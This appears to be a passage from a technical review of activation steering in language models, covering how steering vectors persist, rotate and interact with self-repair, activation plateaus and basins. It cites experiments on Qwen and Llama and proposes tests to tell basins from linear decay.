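Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared a steering vector with the change a model makes by itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of changing a verb from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of translating English to Spanish. Each prompt had two versions, one with correct answers and one with the answers shuffled among the examples. This natural change is the difference between the two versions' activations at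 the last token.

The steering vector was the average output of a few attention heads that help with the task, multiplied by a strength chosen on separate prompts. Its length was 211 in Qwen and 20 in Llama, or 77 and 26 times the typical natural change. Shih and colleagues added it to the shuffled prompts at one early layer, block 7 or 8, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct answer. They scored this against a reference in which they copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

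| Change at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's steering vector, same full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same full length | 18% | −32% |

Copying the correct activation at a single layer had almost no effect, probably because later layers still attended to the shuffled examples. So a successful steering vector need not put the model into the state it would reach without steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely do not match any state that a prompt can produce.

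A linear response could still explain the weak effect of natural-length vectors in both models. Multiplying that effect by the ratio of lengths predicts a large-vector effect of 56% for Qwen, where the measured effect is 54%, and 43% for Llama, where it is 82%. The gap for Llama doesn't rule out a linear response, because the small effects are very uncertain and both of their confidence intervals include zero.

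Shih and colleagues tested the linear explanation more directly in an appendix. They built a control vector nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, with the same length and the same first-order effect on the preference for the correct answer. They also removed the first-order effect from the steering vector. The control scored 10% in Qwen and −14% in Llama, while the altered vector scored 55% and 80%. The linear explanation predicts the opposite, that the control should work and the altered vector should fail.

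Shih and colleagues call this test inconclusive because they had required the lengths to match to within one part in 100,000, and rounding in the bfloat16 number format left errors of about one part in 10,000. Errors that small seem unlikely to explain the result. If the result holds up, the Jacobian at the unsteered activation is nearly useless for predicting the effect of these vectors.

Large vectors aren't always necessary. Shih and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state to represent a different one, without altering the text. The edit covered 16 directions and was as large as the average difference between the two states. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared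 with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. In one version, about 86% of the model's own continuations still followed the edit at each of the next three states. Training had taught the model to use the activation at that token, so a modest change there was enough.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it again

Shih and colleagues tested how a large vector v persists by adding it at its usual layer and subtracting it several layers later. By then, the residual stream has changed by v plus the layers' response to it, m, so the subtraction leaves only m. If the layers have already turned the steering signal into a task representation of their own, m should be enough to sustain the effect.

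The experiments tested eight injected vectors each in Qwen and Llama, across four word tasks, and seven per model had a clear effect to begin with. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest subtractions that left much of the effect in place were at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Unrelated vectors also had a lasting effect on the answer when subtracted after block 9 to 15 in Qwen or 8 to 10 in Llama, so some of the surviving effect may be general disturbance.

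In these cases, v persists because the skip connection carries it forward with an eigenvalue of 1. No self-sustaining signal replaces v in the first half of the network. This memory is much less specific than a recurrent network's line attractor, because the skip connection preserves any vector equally well.

Persistence alone does not produce the effect, because the vector has to be present while the later layers are working. When Shih and colleagues added the same vector after the last block, it scored −3% in Qwen and 6% in Llama. This condition was part of the appendix test, but the rounding problem does not affect it because it required no matching of lengths. The shortcut of treating a steering vector as if it reached the output unchanged worked well for Billa's vectors but would fail here.

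### How the signal's direction changes

The whole signal can change direction greatly even when v persists. Suppose v is 1 unit long and the layers add 3 units at right angles to it. The total still contains all of v, but it points 72° away from v, and v accounts for only a tenth of the total's squared length.

In Sinii and colleagues' experiment, shifts from vectors trained at early layers soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. The early and later vectors could have pointed in different directions from the start, so this alone does not show that a signal turns. The last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B provides stronger evidence. The average shifts there from any two injection layers, except the last, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, which means they were at most 41° apart. An early signal can therefore be almost at right angles to a later layer's own vector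 when it reaches that layer, yet the two can be close together by the last layer. The layers in between must have turned at least one of them.

A cumulative Jacobian with a low effective rank would have this effect, since it sends many inputs towards the same few outputs. But the experiment did not measure Jacobians, and Sinii and colleagues trained all the vectors for the same reward, which also favours vectors with similar effects on the output.

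The vector trained at the last layer had no later layers to rotate it, and the shift it produced had a similarity of only about 0.21 to those produced by the other vectors. It worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the start of the answer without steering recovered about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

Direction still matters at a given layer. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither performed as well as the original.

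Long vectors should turn less than short ones because normalisation limits how much the layers can add. If the layers add 300 units at right angles to the injected vector, a 100-unit vector turns by 72° but a 1,000-unit vector turns by only 17°. Rotation measured with small perturbations may therefore not apply to strong steering.

### Self-repair and activation plateaus

Models can also counteract a change. McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed components from language models and found that later components partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In a related effect, adjacent layers partly cancel each other in models running normally. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two layers' contributions.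 GPT-2 and Phi were the exceptions. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and visible at 21%.

A linear model describes this correction well. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Using layer Jacobians, they found that the next layer cancelled the contribution one for one in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set of directions. In terms of J = I + R, complete cancellation means that R has an eigenvalue near −1 and J has one near 0.

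In other experiments, the response was not proportional to the size of the perturbation. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described activation plateaus, ranges over which a perturbation has little effect on later layers. They also reported that the plateau was shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction, but one of them later lost confidence in that comparison. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where the output barely changes, separated by boundaries where it changes quickly. These regions appeared during training and were more sharply defined in larger models.

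The network's response plateaus around real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from a sparse autoencoder's features and found no comparable plateaus around them. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved gradually from one input's activations to another's and found that later layers could change very little for most of the way, then switch suddenly.

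A linear prediction underestimates the response to a vector long enough to cross the edge of a plateau, because the Jacobian on the plateau is small. For very long vectors it overestimates the response, because normalisation makes the response level off.

Plateaus do not make singular vectors useless for ranking directions. In the linear approximation, the squared size of the response is vᵀPᵀPv, so the perturbations that cause a given response form an ellipsoid. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the edge of the plateau has this shape. They turned activations at layer 2 towards one direction, another direction or a mixture of the two, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. They fitted the edge with the curve

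|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

where x and y are the components along the two directions, each divided by the amount that direction needs on its own. An exponent p of 2 gives an ellipse. A higher exponent means that a mixture has to go further than either direction alone.

The exponent p was about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions across six models, and about 2 for random directions and for those in which activations vary most. For directions from sparse autoencoders and from Mack and Turner's nonlinear search, it was between 2 and 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the higher values as error correction that favours meaningful features over mixtures of them. No single set of eigenvalues can produce an exponent above 2, because a quadratic form always gives an ellipse. But even at p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to go only about 5% further than an ellipse would predict.

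### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that plateaus are parts of basins, regions towards which the layers pull nearby activations. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length fixed, passed each point through a few layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. This speed equals the activation's length times the local Jacobian's amplification in the direction of travel. It was low around real activations and peaked at about 90° on either side.

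Along a path between two real activations, the speed usually rose to a barrier in the middle. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones also lay in low-speed regions, but two of them were typically in the same region, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

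In a region of low speed, nearby states separate more slowly than they do elsewhere on the circle. Such a region is not necessarily an attractor in the sense of a recurrent network's fixed points, because an attractor brings nearby states together. Finlayson and colleagues have separate evidence that artificial activations move. Many layers shortened these activations, though layers rarely shorten real ones. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at close to the normal rate, as if they had moved to a more ordinary region.

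Under this account, steering works when it moves an activation across the barrier between two basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the first answer token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?", and the activations of later tokens also lay in that basin. Those later activations are weak evidence that the layers maintain the steering signal, because the model generated each later token from text that already began with a refusal.

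The account can also be tested by using it to choose the steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the next basin. They compared this with the best fixed strength and with the best per-token strength found by trying many values.

| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese next tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese next tokens, other web text |
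|---|---|---|
| Original vector, no tuning | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Slowest point of the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin closed about 9% of the gap between the best fixed strength and the best possible strength on Wikipedia, and 37% on other text. It needed almost no tuning, so the geometry contains useful information about strength. But the comparison included no other method that adapts the strength to each token. The best strength also varies with context in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, which has no basins.

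### Telling a basin from an eigenvalue

Decay set by an eigenvalue removes the same fraction of a perturbation whatever its size. A basin has a threshold. Smaller perturbations disappear, while larger ones carry the activation to a different stable state. A one-dimensional example shows why the Jacobian at the starting point cannot distinguish the two. Compare the linear map x′ = 0.5x with

x′ = x − x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

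Both maps have a derivative of 0.5 at x = 0. The second map has stable states at 0 and 1 and a threshold at 0.5.

| Size of the perturbation | Linear map after 10 layers | Map with basins after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

A natural test is to inject one direction at many strengths and measure the fraction of the perturbation that remains at each later layer. If a fixed eigenvalue governs propagation, that fraction is the same at every strength. If normalisation affects propagation, the fraction changes gradually as strength increases. If the perturbation crosses into another basin of attraction, the fraction jumps at a threshold strength, and perturbations of different sizes above that threshold converge to the same state.

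How fully diffusion language models correct an edit to their activations depends on the edit's size, but this evidence fits more than one explanation. These models start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of one such model, LLaDA, contain an estimate of how much of the text is complete. They changed this estimate at layer 6 by adding the difference between the average activations at two stages of completion, then tracked it with small networks trained to read it at each layer. After most edits, the estimate had almost returned to its original value by the final layers, but edits towards an extreme value, such as that of a fully completed text, left a lasting error.

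The difference could come from a threshold or from the limit that normalisation places on each layer's output. The input also shows how many tokens are still masked, so later layers may recompute the estimate. Huginn, a looped model, loses edits for a similar reason, since it receives its prompt on every pass.

Shih and colleagues' subtraction test does not rule out basins either, because subtracting a long vector is itself a large perturbation. In the map above, a perturbation of 0.6 grows to 0.967 after ten layers. Subtracting 0.6 then leaves 0.367, which is below the threshold and decays to zero even though the new state was stable.

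Subtracting only part of the vector would be a better test. Suppose we add 0.6 and subtract 0.4. If we do both at once, the remaining 0.2 decays to zero. If we wait ten layers before subtracting 0.4, the state drops to 0.567, which is still above the threshold, and then returns to 1. A skip connection that only carries the vector forward would leave 0.2 in either case. In a real model, we would compare delayed and immediate subtraction at several strengths, and check that the final activation settles close to activations the model produces without steering.
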